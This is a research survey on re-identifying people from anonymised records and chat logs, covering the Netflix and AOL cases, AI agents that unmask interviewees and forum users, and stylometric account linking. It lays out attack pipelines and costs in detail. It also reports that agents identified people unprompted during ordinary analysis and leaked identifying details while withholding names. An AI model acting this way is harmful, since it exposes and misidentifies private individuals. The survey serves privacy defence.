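### The same task with language models

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether general-purpose AI agents could match sparse records, a task that had once required a specially designed algorithm. They drew 1,000 Netflix customers at random and repeated this three times. For each target they picked two, four, six or eight ratings, shifted about half of them by one star, and moved every date by up to 21 days in either direction. The attacker then had to find the target's record among the 1,000.

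The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, both from 2025. They could open files and run code but could not search the web. The researchers gave them general instructions to compare films, star ratings, dates and overall patterns. For comparison, they ran the 2008 method on the same data, allowing matching dates to differ by up to either 14 or 21 days.

| Ratings known | 2008 method, 14-day limit | 2008 method, 21-day limit | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
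|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With eight ratings, there was little room to improve on the older method. With two, GPT-5 found far more targets. Ko and colleagues' summary compares its 79.2 per cent with the older method's 56.0 per cent. The older method's 60.2 per cent with a 21-day limit is the fairer comparison, because that limit fits the errors they had added. Claude 4.5's result with two ratings varied between the three samples, with a reported spread of 19 percentage points. The researchers read its failed runs and found that it often left several plausible candidates unresolved, whereas GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose between them.

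Always guessing was the right strategy in this test, because every pool contained exactly one correct record and a wrong guess scored no worse than declining to answer. That may account for part of GPT-5's lead, since the 2008 method gives no answer when the best match doesn't stand out. A real attacker often doesn't know whether the target is in the data, and the experiment didn't measure how often the agents would choose someone else's record if the target's was missing. The full dataset is also 480 times as large as the pool, so the same two ratings should produce about 480 times as many accidental matches.

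The experiment is better evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to devise a score, choose its constants and set a threshold. In 2026 an attacker could describe the task in ordinary language and leave the agent to work out the method. That makes the attack available to people who could not have programmed it, such as a curious colleague.

### What carries over to chat logs

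Companion chats share the property that made the Netflix records vulnerable. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2019) reviews a decade of similar attacks, including ones on location records, card payments and browsing histories. In each case, a few quasi-identifiers together were enough to identify someone. A year of chats contains hundreds of them, and the unusual ones are the most useful. Few people in Port Ellery would mention a sister's wedding at the lighthouse, so that detail narrows the search more than night shifts, which thousands might mention.

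Errors in a few facts give little protection. Details invented in role-play can mislead an attacker who rules out everyone who doesn't fit them, but under a scoring method a false fact rules nobody out and only fails to add to the score, as with the blockbuster in the example. For the same reason, an operator who moves each date in a log by a week or two, or deletes a few revealing sentences, leaves most of the score intact. Narayanan and Shmatikov think companies should have to show that their data can't be linked to people, and that removing identifiers is useful mainly to "keep honest people honest", for example by making it harder for employees to look up someone they know.

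But the method can't run directly on a chat. Every Netflix rating refers to a numbered film, so a computer can tell whether two records contain the same one. The nurse writes "it's MS", while a friend's post might mention her "bad news from the neurologist". Somebody has to recognise that both may refer to the same event, and that "I was 31" gives her age when her husband died, not her age now. An earlier project avoided this difficulty by searching forum posts on the recommendation site MovieLens for film titles and matching them to the posters' ratings. Film titles are easy to spot, but most of what people tell a companion has no standard name.

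The weights are also harder to set. Netflix's data showed exactly how many customers had rated each film, but no table lists how many people in a city have a sister who married at a lighthouse. An attacker has to estimate that number, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

The Netflix attack also starts from a person the attacker already knows something about. The nurse's colleague could use much the same method on a leaked collection of chat logs, matching details about the ward and the wedding instead of film ratings. A stranger who has only the nurse's log must first find people who might have written it, as reporters did with the searches that AOL released in 2006.

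## Finding a person from clues in the text: AOL searches and AI agents

In August 2006, reporters traced one of AOL's users by reading her searches, working out what sort of person had typed them and checking their guess against public sources. They had no second set of records to compare with hers. AI agents can now do this kind of work in minutes, for a few dollars or less per person.

### User 4417749

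On 4 August 2006, AOL's research division posted about 20 million searches on a public website, though it meant them for academic researchers. Some 658,000 subscribers had made the searches between March and May. Jesdanun (2006) reported in *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* that AOL had replaced each user name with a number, which appeared on all of that person's searches. AOL had not redacted the searches. Some contained Social Security numbers, and many people had looked up their own names.

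*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular housing development, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters used these clues and phone listings to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed that they were hers and said, "My goodness, it's my whole personal life."

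She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, but told the reporters that she often researched her friends' illnesses to calm their worries. Someone who had identified her correctly could still have drawn the wrong conclusions about her health from her searches.

AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it. The company called the release "a screw-up" in a statement quoted in Nakashima's *AOL Takes Down Site With Users' Search Data* (2006). The World Privacy Forum complained to the FTC that AOL's privacy policy had never mentioned publishing searches (*FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases*, 2006). AOL's chief technology officer left, and the company fired the researcher who had posted the data and that researcher's supervisor. Its chief executive wrote to staff that the employees responsible had not taken their proposal to the privacy team.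 AOL settled a class action over the release in 2013.

AOL normally kept each user's searches for one month, a spokesman told Barbaro and Zeller. The published searches came from a separate system for researchers, which held three months of searches but no screen names. It therefore held a longer record of Arnold's searches than the system that identified her. The spokesman knew of nobody else who had been identified from the data, although several bloggers claimed to have identified other users. Nobody measured how many of the 658,000 users a determined reader could have identified.

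### From clues to a name

In these experiments, an AI agent is a language model that can search the web, read the results and decide what to look for next. Researchers have mostly withheld their prompts and tools, but the steps they describe are much like the ones the reporters took. The log of the nurse in Port Ellery can be used to illustrate those steps.

The agent first turns the log into a profile of its author, a renal nurse of about 32 whose husband died in late February of the previous year and whose sister married at a lighthouse on 14 June. It then looks for candidates in public sources, such as the hospital's staff page, death notices from the week the husband died and posts about the wedding. It rules out most candidates by comparing them with the rest of the profile, including a nurse whose husband is alive and a widow who is 70.

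Finally, the agent looks for evidence that it did not use to find the candidate. If a death notice led it to the nurse, a photograph of her crying in a green dress at the lighthouse is good corroboration, while a second notice of the same death adds almost nothing. Without this step, an agent can easily settle on the wrong person, because many people fit part of any profile.

### The AOL searches, twenty years later

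Ko and colleagues, whose agents also matched the Netflix records, returned to the AOL searches in 2026. They excluded histories in which people appeared to have searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, then chose 40 others with repeated references to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. They gave these searches to an agent running on Google's Gemini, which could also search the web. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate.

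Arnold's history might not have passed the filter, which removed any history containing a full name that could plausibly be the searcher's. The agent therefore relied on less direct clues. Some people had searched for their business's web domain or licence, which also appeared in public registers. For others, the agent combined a workplace or profession with local details, or found a public record of an unusual project title or competition.

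The researchers picked histories that were full of clues, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate of the risk to AOL's users in general. They also checked the names against public evidence, whereas the reporters had asked Arnold directly. Still, an agent with no purpose-built software found ten names beyond the one the reporters had published, in data that had been public for two decades.

### Anthropic's interviews

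In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. The interviews resemble companion chats more closely than searches do, because the AI asked follow-up questions. Three groups of researchers tried to identify participants among the 125 scientists interviewed.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, first used a language model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications matching each description, which took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents per interview. Li judged that it found the right publication for six of the 24. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. A paper with several authors may only narrow the search to those people.

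Ko and colleagues also confirmed six cases, but could not tell whether they were the same six. In one case, the interviewee had described their approach to research in almost the same words that appeared on a public profile.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research. The agent named 11 people and refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two, a precision of 82 per cent. The nine correct names were 27 per cent of the interviews tried, almost the same rate as in Li's study, where six were 25 per cent. As shares of all 125 scientists, the nine and Li's six are 7 and 5 per cent.

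Wen and Li (2026) made a broader attempt in *AGENTDOXX*, covering all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in ordinary jobs. They ran the search up to four times for each promising interview and kept a name only if it came up at least three times. Forty-three interviews (3.4 per cent) passed, and the rate was higher among scientists than among other workers. Repeating the search removes some lucky guesses, but a wrong name would still pass if the model made the same mistake each time. None of these studies had a list of the participants' real names to check against.

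Li noticed that several participants had become identifiable only after the interviewer asked for more detail. Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

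### Forum profiles with a known answer

To measure how often re-identification succeeds, researchers need people whose names they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the user's name, account handles, personal websites and anything else that would lead straight to the person. It left in employers, universities, cities, hobbies and the names of colleagues.

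The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, a recall of 67 per cent. It gave 25 wrong names, so its precision was 90 per cent, and it mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Results on Reddit were more mixed:

| People the agent tried to identify | Correctly named | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users with LinkedIn links | 67% | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 52% | 72% |
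| 36 Reddit users seeking career advice | 25% | 90% |

Many of the career-advice users had written about software jobs without naming employers or projects. All three groups are easier to find than most pseudonymous users, because they had revealed their identities themselves and had little reason to hide other facts.

Lermen and colleagues accept that this inflates recall, but argue that a careful attacker should not guess wrong more often about ordinary accounts. Even if they are right, precision would fall when few of the accounts belong to people who can be found. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 accounts, and only 100 belong to people with enough public information to be identified. At the Hacker News rates, the agent would name about 67 of those 100 correctly and 7 wrongly. If it also gave wrong names for 7.4 per cent of the other 900, that would add about 67 mistakes, and fewer than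 half of its names would be right. The attacker could improve on this by discarding doubtful matches, but would then find fewer people.

### AgentDoxx

The most detailed test so far is Wen and Li's AgentDoxx. They started with 822 people who had identified themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work, and collected facts from web pages these people had linked to. A language model used the facts to write an invented interview with each person, in the style of Anthropic's interviews. The researchers then checked the interviews and removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones, and were right 49.3 per cent of the time.

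Wen and Li tested fifteen combinations of model and settings. The best five identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the people. An answer counted as correct if it included the right name, even alongside wrong ones. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. A company can block suspicious requests to a model it hosts, but not to copies that people run themselves.

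The agents could make up to ten searches per interview, and the hard part was finding a page that named the right person. Once such a page appeared in the results, the agents identified the person 91.2 per cent of the time. Three models could name 15 to 28 per cent of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training. This is a danger mainly for people who already have a lot written about them online, as those who hold public question-and-answer sessions often do.

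The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which names were correct. Among the six strongest combinations with web search, precision was 18 to 45 per cent for all names, but 89 to 97 per cent for names the model had marked as high-confidence. An attacker with thousands of logs could keep only the high-confidence names.

#### How much redaction helped

Wen and Li tested several protections on 143 of the interviews, each already identified by at least one model. The table shows the average success of twelve combinations of model and settings.

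| Protection | People identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Software masks names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A specially trained model finds identifying passages, which are removed | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% |
| An instruction tells the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

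The masking software changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, and Kimi K3 still identified 85.3 per cent of the people. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and the years it took. Wen and Li trained a small model to find such phrases by showing it which parts of other interviews had helped agents identify people. Removing the passages it marked changed 2.64 per cent of the text and cut the average success rate by more than half.

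False details worked about as well on average, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right candidate. False details also make the text less useful when accuracy matters. A companion's developer, for instance, would train a model on conversations in which a user's bereavement or illness no longer made sense.

### When nobody asked for a name

An agent may also identify someone while doing an ordinary job. Ko and colleagues tested this with InferLink, a set of invented workplace tasks. Each task gave the agent two tables of ten records, one with known identities and one without. One person appeared in both and could be matched through quasi-identifiers such as work hours or an unusual number of refunds. In some versions, the user asked only for an analysis, such as whether customers who wrote more reviews also spent more. In others, the user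 named a person and asked the agent to find their anonymous record.

The researchers ran the tasks with and without an instruction to protect privacy. The last two columns show how often the agent completed its assigned task.

| Request | Model | Identified the person | With privacy instruction | Completed the task | With privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
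| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82% | 75% |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
| Find a named person | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |
| Find a named person | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |
| Find a named person | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |

Ko and colleagues' tasks made accidental identification likely because every question needed both tables, and with ten records in each, the match was easy to notice. But an employee of a companion app could create much the same situation by giving an agent pseudonymous chats and a customer list, then asking whether grieving users renew their subscriptions more often.

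The instruction worked well here, but with it Claude 4.5 failed more than half of the tasks that involved a named person. It was less reliable in AgentDoxx, where some models followed it completely but Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people than without it. In 37 per cent of the cases where agents withheld a name, they had already found it in their searches. Many still described the person closely. One agent left out a researcher's name but gave the field, a rare job title and two institutions, enough for a reader to find the person.

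An instruction like this can keep a well-meaning employee from learning who wrote a log, but it does little against a stalker, who can leave it out.

### How well the results apply to companion users

Most of the people these agents found had public careers, and most of the text was about their work. In AgentDoxx, average recall was 51 per cent for professors but 6 per cent for actors, even though actors are often famous. Wen and Li attribute this to the clues, because a professor's research topic and university may fit only one person, while a film's credits list many actors. Companion users tend to talk about other things. Few of the Replika users in Ta-Johnson's survey listed work among their usual topics.

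The nurse's log mentions no publications, and a staff page may not list her. The best clues to her identity are her husband's death and her sister's wedding. Families often announce such events publicly, with dates, and few people in one city will share the combination. None of these experiments tested how often an agent can find someone from such clues. The AOL histories come closest, but the ten successes relied largely on businesses, institutions and public projects. If a user's family posts nothing about these events, a stranger might find no page to match to the log.

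Researchers tend to choose texts with many clues, so their success rates are too high for the average companion user. But an attacker can also choose such texts, as Li did with a language model before starting any searches. At Lermen and colleagues' prices, trying to identify all of the more than 400,000 users exposed in the Chattee Chat leak would cost between $400,000 and $1.6 million. Searching only for the users with the thousand most revealing logs would cost between $1,000 and $4,000, plus the cost of sorting the logs. The people most at risk would therefore be those who had told their companions the most.

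Mistaken identifications would affect people who did not write the logs. In AgentDoxx, agents sometimes had the right name in their search results but chose another answer, and in 81.6 per cent of those cases they named a specific wrong person.

### People who already know the author

An ex-partner, a relative or a colleague already knows that the nurse is a widow, without needing an obituary. They start with her and look for her log, which is often much easier than identifying a stranger from a log.

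Finding her is easier still if they know that she uses the app. *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research* (2014) explains why, using the example of someone who tells a friend they have joined a survey panel. A stranger who finds a matching record has to consider people outside the panel with the same characteristics, but the friend can rule them out. In Port Ellery, 1,500 hospital nurses are in their early thirties. If one in a hundred of them uses the app and all their logs leak, a colleague has 15 logs to read, and only one is likely to mention the renal ward and a dead husband.

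Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, estimated this risk for students on EdX, an online learning site. Harvard and MIT had published 476,532 student records after blurring details so that each record matched at least four others on the facts they considered identifying. Cohen considered what different people might know about a student, including which courses the student had taken. The facts available to a casual acquaintance fitted only one record for 6.7 per cent of students, or 8.7 per cent if the acquaintance also knew the student's level of education. These percentages count records that stand out, not people whom someone has found. Cohen also searched LinkedIn for 135 students and identified three.

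An acquaintance may know the same facts that a person wrote in free text, but will rarely word them the same way. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who knows three facts about a person, perhaps from social media or from knowing them. The study drew the facts at random from each record, paraphrased them, and compared embeddings to find the record that best fitted all three. Comparing embeddings avoids the problem that stopped the Netflix method from working on chats, because "it's MS" and "bad news from the neurologist" can match without sharing a word. After Microsoft's commercial redaction tool had processed patient descriptions from medical exam questions, the attacker could still infer 74 per cent of the information in them.

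That figure is the share of information exposed, not of people identified. The attacker's three facts were also always true and in the record, whereas a real ex-partner may misremember dates or know things the user never told the chatbot. But an ex-partner usually knows far more than three facts.

Few tests have used human readers. In *Textwash* (2022), people tried to name the subjects of redacted descriptions and succeeded for 18 per cent of the famous ones but only 2 per cent of the semi-famous. Readers may recognise people they already know about, though knowing about a celebrity's public life differs from knowing about a sister's private one. None of these studies had a real friend, relative or former partner try to recognise someone's log.

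The nurse's sister would know whose log it was from a single message about her unannounced pregnancy or about a speech at the lighthouse, and she could then read about the diagnosis and the night in May. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove the events as well as mask the names, which would also remove much of what makes the conversations useful for training a companion.

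## Linking two accounts by content and writing style

Suppose the nurse in Port Ellery also posts on a public forum for people with multiple sclerosis, under a different screen name. Someone who gets hold of her chat log could look for a forum account by the same person, comparing writing style, personal details, or both. If the forum account shows her face or mentions her name, linking it to the log also re-identifies the log.

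### Counting habits of style

Stylometry identifies or compares authors by measurable habits of writing. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts the classic case, *The Federalist Papers*. In 1963 the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used counts of 70 function words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed essays. Function words, such as "of" and "while", have a mainly grammatical role, so a writer tends to use them at similar rates whatever the topic.

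A single writing habit reveals very little about who wrote a text. In his blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Arvind Narayanan gave the example of choosing between "since" and "because". People use the two words in different proportions, but knowing someone's proportion typically provides less than one bit of information, which isn't enough to halve the number of candidates, so an attacker has to combine many such habits.

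*Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) uses a standard set of features that includes function words, punctuation, misspellings, word lengths, parts of speech, and sequences of two or three letters. Letter sequences pick up spellings and word endings that nobody thought to list in advance.

A program converts the counts into rates. This gives each text a list of numbers, called a vector. Comparing these rates directly would let common features outweigh rare ones. One widely used measure, Burrows's Delta, therefore expresses each rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the average across writers. It then averages the differences between two texts. The table compares the nurse's log with two forum accounts, using invented rates per 1,000 words.

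| Feature | Average writer (standard deviation) | Nurse's log | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "just" | 4 (2) | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| "because" | 2 (1) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Commas | 50 (10) | 40 | 44 | 60 |
| Delta from the log | | 0 | 0.47 | 2.17 |

Account A is much closer to the log, though with only three features many strangers would be just as close. Unlike Delta, a classifier learns which features matter for each candidate. It finds the combination of features that best separates the candidate's known texts from everyone else's, then scores the unknown text against that combination. The candidates are then ranked by score.

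These methods require a fair amount of text. Overdorf and Greenstadt used samples of 500 words, and they cite earlier research that found 4,500 words enough to model an author. The ten messages from the nurse's log total only about 110 words, but a user who sends a thousand messages of ten words each has written 10,000.

### One author among 100,000 blogs

Until 2012, researchers had mostly tested stylometry on no more than a few hundred authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested it on 100,000 blogs. They took three random posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and ranked all the blogs as possible sources. The program used about 1,200 features chosen to reflect style rather than subject matter.

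According to Narayanan's post, the program ranked the right blog first in 20 per cent of cases and among the top 20 in 35 per cent. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 times. Accuracy rose to between 30 and 35 per cent for blogs with 40 to 50 other posts to learn from, about twice the average number. The program could also give no answer when the best match didn't stand out, much as in the Netflix attack. This raised precision from 20 to over 80 per cent but halved recall to about 10 per cent.

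Posts from the same blog share an audience and a tone as well as an author, so the researchers ran a harder test on about 2,000 pairs of blogs with the same owner, which they found through Google profiles. Given one blog of a pair, the program picked the other out of 99,999 about 12 per cent of the time. When it declined to guess in doubtful cases, precision rose to over 50 per cent and recall again halved. An attacker who relied on style alone would have found about 6 per cent of these bloggers, and nearly half the names they gave would have been wrong.

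### When the two texts are of different kinds

A companion chat and a forum post differ more than two blogs do. Overdorf and Greenstadt measured how much such differences reduce the accuracy of authorship classifiers. They found people who had publicly linked a Twitter account to a blog or a Reddit account and had written at least 10,000 words on each, then tested classifiers on groups of up to 50 of them. The classifier named the right author 83.5 per cent of the time when the known and unknown texts came from the same site, but only 34.3 per cent of the time when they came from different sites.

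Keeping only the habits that stay the same from site to site made matching less accurate. With ten bloggers as candidates for a set of tweets, using the 5,000 most stable features instead of all 20,000 or so cut accuracy from 37.6 to 31.3 per cent, apparently because the habits that best distinguish people are also the ones that change most.

Other remedies raised accuracy to as much as 70 per cent. One was to add writing by unrelated people from the same site as the unknown text, so that the classifier could learn which features were common there. Another was to split a long account into 500-word pieces and average the results. If both accounts were long, the researchers could also train a classifier on each, test it on the other and combine the two results. Somebody with a leaked chat database could use all three methods, because it would contain thousands of other users' chats as well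 as the target's.

These classifiers always choose one of the candidates, even if none of them is the author. Given ten colleagues as candidates, a classifier would name one of them even if none had used the app.

### Author embeddings

Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly used neural networks to learn which features of a text to measure. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a model that turns a collection of short texts into an embedding of 512 numbers. The researchers trained one version on Reddit comments by a million people to produce similar embeddings for samples by the same person and dissimilar embeddings for samples by different people.

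This version ranked the right author in its top eight for 65.6 per cent of Reddit users and 41.6 per cent of fan-fiction writers, though it was not trained on fan fiction. A version trained on fan fiction did so for only 12.1 per cent of Reddit users. Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that such models are not universal, and attributed Reddit's advantage as training data to its size and range of topics.

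A network that learns its own features may pick up topic as well as style. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) examined a version of LUAR and found that its distances between authors tracked differences in style and, less closely, in subject matter. The model might therefore match the nurse with someone else who writes about kidney patients.

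Matching accounts by writing style is much more accurate with more text. *PersonalBench* (2026) used LUAR to tell whether blog posts had the same author, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. LUAR scored 0.76 when comparing single posts and 0.96 when comparing groups of five. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reported similar scores for LUAR, from 0.957 to 0.967, and preferred it to five other models. Even a score of 0.96 leaves many false matches when an attacker has to search a large pool, because a stranger's text looks more similar than the true match about 4 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 strangers, an average of 400 would rank ahead of the right person.

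Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, made the largest advance in matching texts of different kinds by the same writer. In one example, the attacker has instructions for making a curtain tie-back and must find the same writer's news article about an earthquake among texts by tens of thousands of people. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral language model on pairs of texts by nearly 200,000 authors, using each author's two least similar texts so that the model could not rely on topic. One version of the model embeds every text separately and retrieves the 100 closest to the unknown text. A second version then processes the unknown text together with each of the 100 and reorders them.

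| Method | Right author in top eight, longer texts | Right author in top eight, shorter texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings, which compare meaning | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| LUAR | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| Best earlier system | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 48.3% | 68.4% |

The longer texts had a median of 581 words and the shorter ones 206, but they came from separate collections, so the table doesn't show that shorter texts are easier to attribute. A top-eight ranking gives an attacker a list short enough to read and compare the facts in each account, but it doesn't identify the writer.

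### Comparing what people reveal

Lermen and colleagues, whose web-searching agents identified Hacker News users, also built a four-stage method for comparing two collections of accounts. It relies mainly on what people write about, which stylometry researchers take care to exclude.

The attacker first has a language model extract a list of facts from the nurse's log, such as renal nurse, Port Ellery, widowed at 31, multiple sclerosis, one sister. The model then makes a similar list for every account on the forum. An embedding model turns each list into numbers, and the attacker retrieves the accounts whose numbers are closest to the nurse's. This is fast enough for a very large pool of accounts, but it can't reliably tell the nurse from another young widow with the same illness.

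A more capable language model therefore reads the shortlist and reasons about which account is the best match. It might reject a candidate who mentioned a husband last month. In the last stage, calibration, the attacker gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards those below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer wrong matches but also fewer people found.

#### LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts

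Lermen and colleagues looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. As in the web-search test, these people had linked the two accounts themselves, and the researchers removed direct identifiers before matching. Grok 4.1 Fast picked one of the 100 closest accounts, or none, and GPT-5.2 checked the choice and gave it a confidence rating.

The method found 45.1 per cent of the people at 99 per cent precision, or about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent.

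The Netflix method was a weak baseline because it needs facts in fixed categories. The researchers gave it 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, which left out most of what people had written. They didn't compare their method with LUAR or any other model of writing style, and they left combining style and content to later work. The table is more useful for showing what each stage adds than for comparing methods. Its last two columns come from a test on Reddit accounts.

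| Method | LinkedIn, recall at 90% precision | LinkedIn, recall at 99% precision | Reddit, recall at 90% precision | Reddit, recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and sorting | Not used | Not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

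On LinkedIn, reasoning increased recall tenfold at 99 per cent precision but only doubled it at 90 per cent. Embedding search often finds the right account but is poor at distinguishing correct matches from wrong ones, so an attacker who wants almost no mistakes has to discard most of its matches.

#### Accounts split by a year

For the Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues split each of 5,000 users' accounts into an earlier and a later part and deleted a year of comments in between. The attacker had to match each earlier part with its later one among 10,000 candidates, half of which came from users outside the 5,000. The gap removed shared news and passing circumstances, so the method had to rely on lasting facts such as a city, a profession or a hobby. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the summaries and chose a match from the 15 closest candidates.

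The sorting stage made a large difference. GPT-5-mini compared the proposed matches two at a time, in a kind of tournament, and ranked them from most to least plausible. Sorting requires many targets at once, so someone with a leaked database could use it, but a stalker looking for one person could not.

Someone who deletes a companion account and opens another a year later is in this situation. But the two halves of a single account are likely to be more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps apart. Every user also had at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, and many forum users write far less.

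#### How overlap affects recall

Lermen and colleagues used film discussions to measure how much two accounts need to have in common to be linked. They found 9,781 people who had posted in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones during 2024, and treated each person's posts in the main forum and in the smaller ones as separate accounts. A language model reduced the posts to film titles, estimated ratings and dates. GPT-5.2 then judged the likely matches.

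| Films mentioned in both accounts | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Recall was far lower than in the Netflix tests, where most of the attacker's facts came from the target's own record. Here the attacker doesn't know which films the two accounts share, and each account mentions films that the other doesn't. The ratings are guesses based on the tone of comments. Linking chat logs to forum posts would involve the same problems.

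The table probably overstates the effect of overlap alone, because people whose two accounts have ten films in common also tend to have written more in each. Either way, the heaviest users are the easiest to link. Most people in the test had only one or two films in common between their accounts, and the method missed over 90 per cent of them.

### Larger pools and missing targets

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

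Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase costs about nine percentage points, or about 14 for embedding search without the reasoning stage. Extended to a million candidates, the line gives 45 per cent, and to 100 million, 27 per cent. Nobody has tested the method on pools of that size, and the researchers call a similar projection for Reddit coarse.

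For a pool of 400,000 users, the size of the Chattee Chat leak, the formula gives 49 per cent. But an attacker matching LinkedIn profiles to companion logs would have much less to compare, because companion users seldom discuss their careers.

The effect of missing targets can be far greater. In the tests above, every target had an account in the pool. Most people on a forum for multiple sclerosis have never used a given companion app, and a careful attacker should make no match for them. Lermen and colleagues express precision as:

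Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have an account in the pool. Of those targets, the attacker matches a share T to the correct account and a share W to a wrong one. Of the targets with no account in the pool, the attacker matches a share F to some account.

Suppose T is 50 per cent and W and F are both 5 per cent. Precision is then 91 per cent if every target is in the pool, but 9 per cent if only one in 100 is.

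Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could still find at least 9 per cent of the people present, at 90 per cent precision, when only one target in 10,000 had a match. That would require F to be about one in a million, but they had only 5,000 absent targets to test. They must therefore have observed no false matches among those 5,000 at a threshold that still found 9 per cent of the targets who were present. This is a good result, but a true F of one in 10,000 would produce it more often than not, and would reduce precision to about 8 per cent.

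An attacker avoids this problem if they already know that the nurse uses the app or can check a few matches by hand.

Lermen and colleagues caution, as they do for their web-search tests, that people who link their own accounts are easier to find than average. Overdorf and Greenstadt's main tests have the same bias, as does the test on pairs of blogs. A user who keeps a companion account secret is likely to reveal less in both accounts. The nurse might never mention her job or her late husband on the forum.

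### Paraphrase and role-play as disguises

Narayanan wrote in 2012 that manually changing one's writing style seemed to be enough to defeat his group's method, but few people would keep it up through a year of chats. An operator could instead have a language model reword the logs. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a system that profiles an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from a few texts, then uses the profile to guide the paraphrase. This may hide the nurse's style, but if the paraphrase keeps the diagnosis and the wedding, an attacker can still link her accounts by comparing those facts.

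Role-play is common in companion chats and might disguise both a user's writing style and the facts about them. No published study appears to have measured how well matching by content or by style links companion role-play to a user's other writing. The available evidence comes instead from authors who invented personas for publication.

Overdorf and Greenstadt tested three such personas, each with ten candidates including the true author. They reported the share of text samples that their methods attributed correctly.

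| Persona | Basic method | Averaging | Added text from the same medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Steve Jobs, a parody blog by Daniel Lyons | 70% | 100% | 87% |
| Invisible Obama, a parody Twitter account by Ian Schafer | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Claire North, a pen name of the novelist Catherine Webb | 0% | 0% | 5% |

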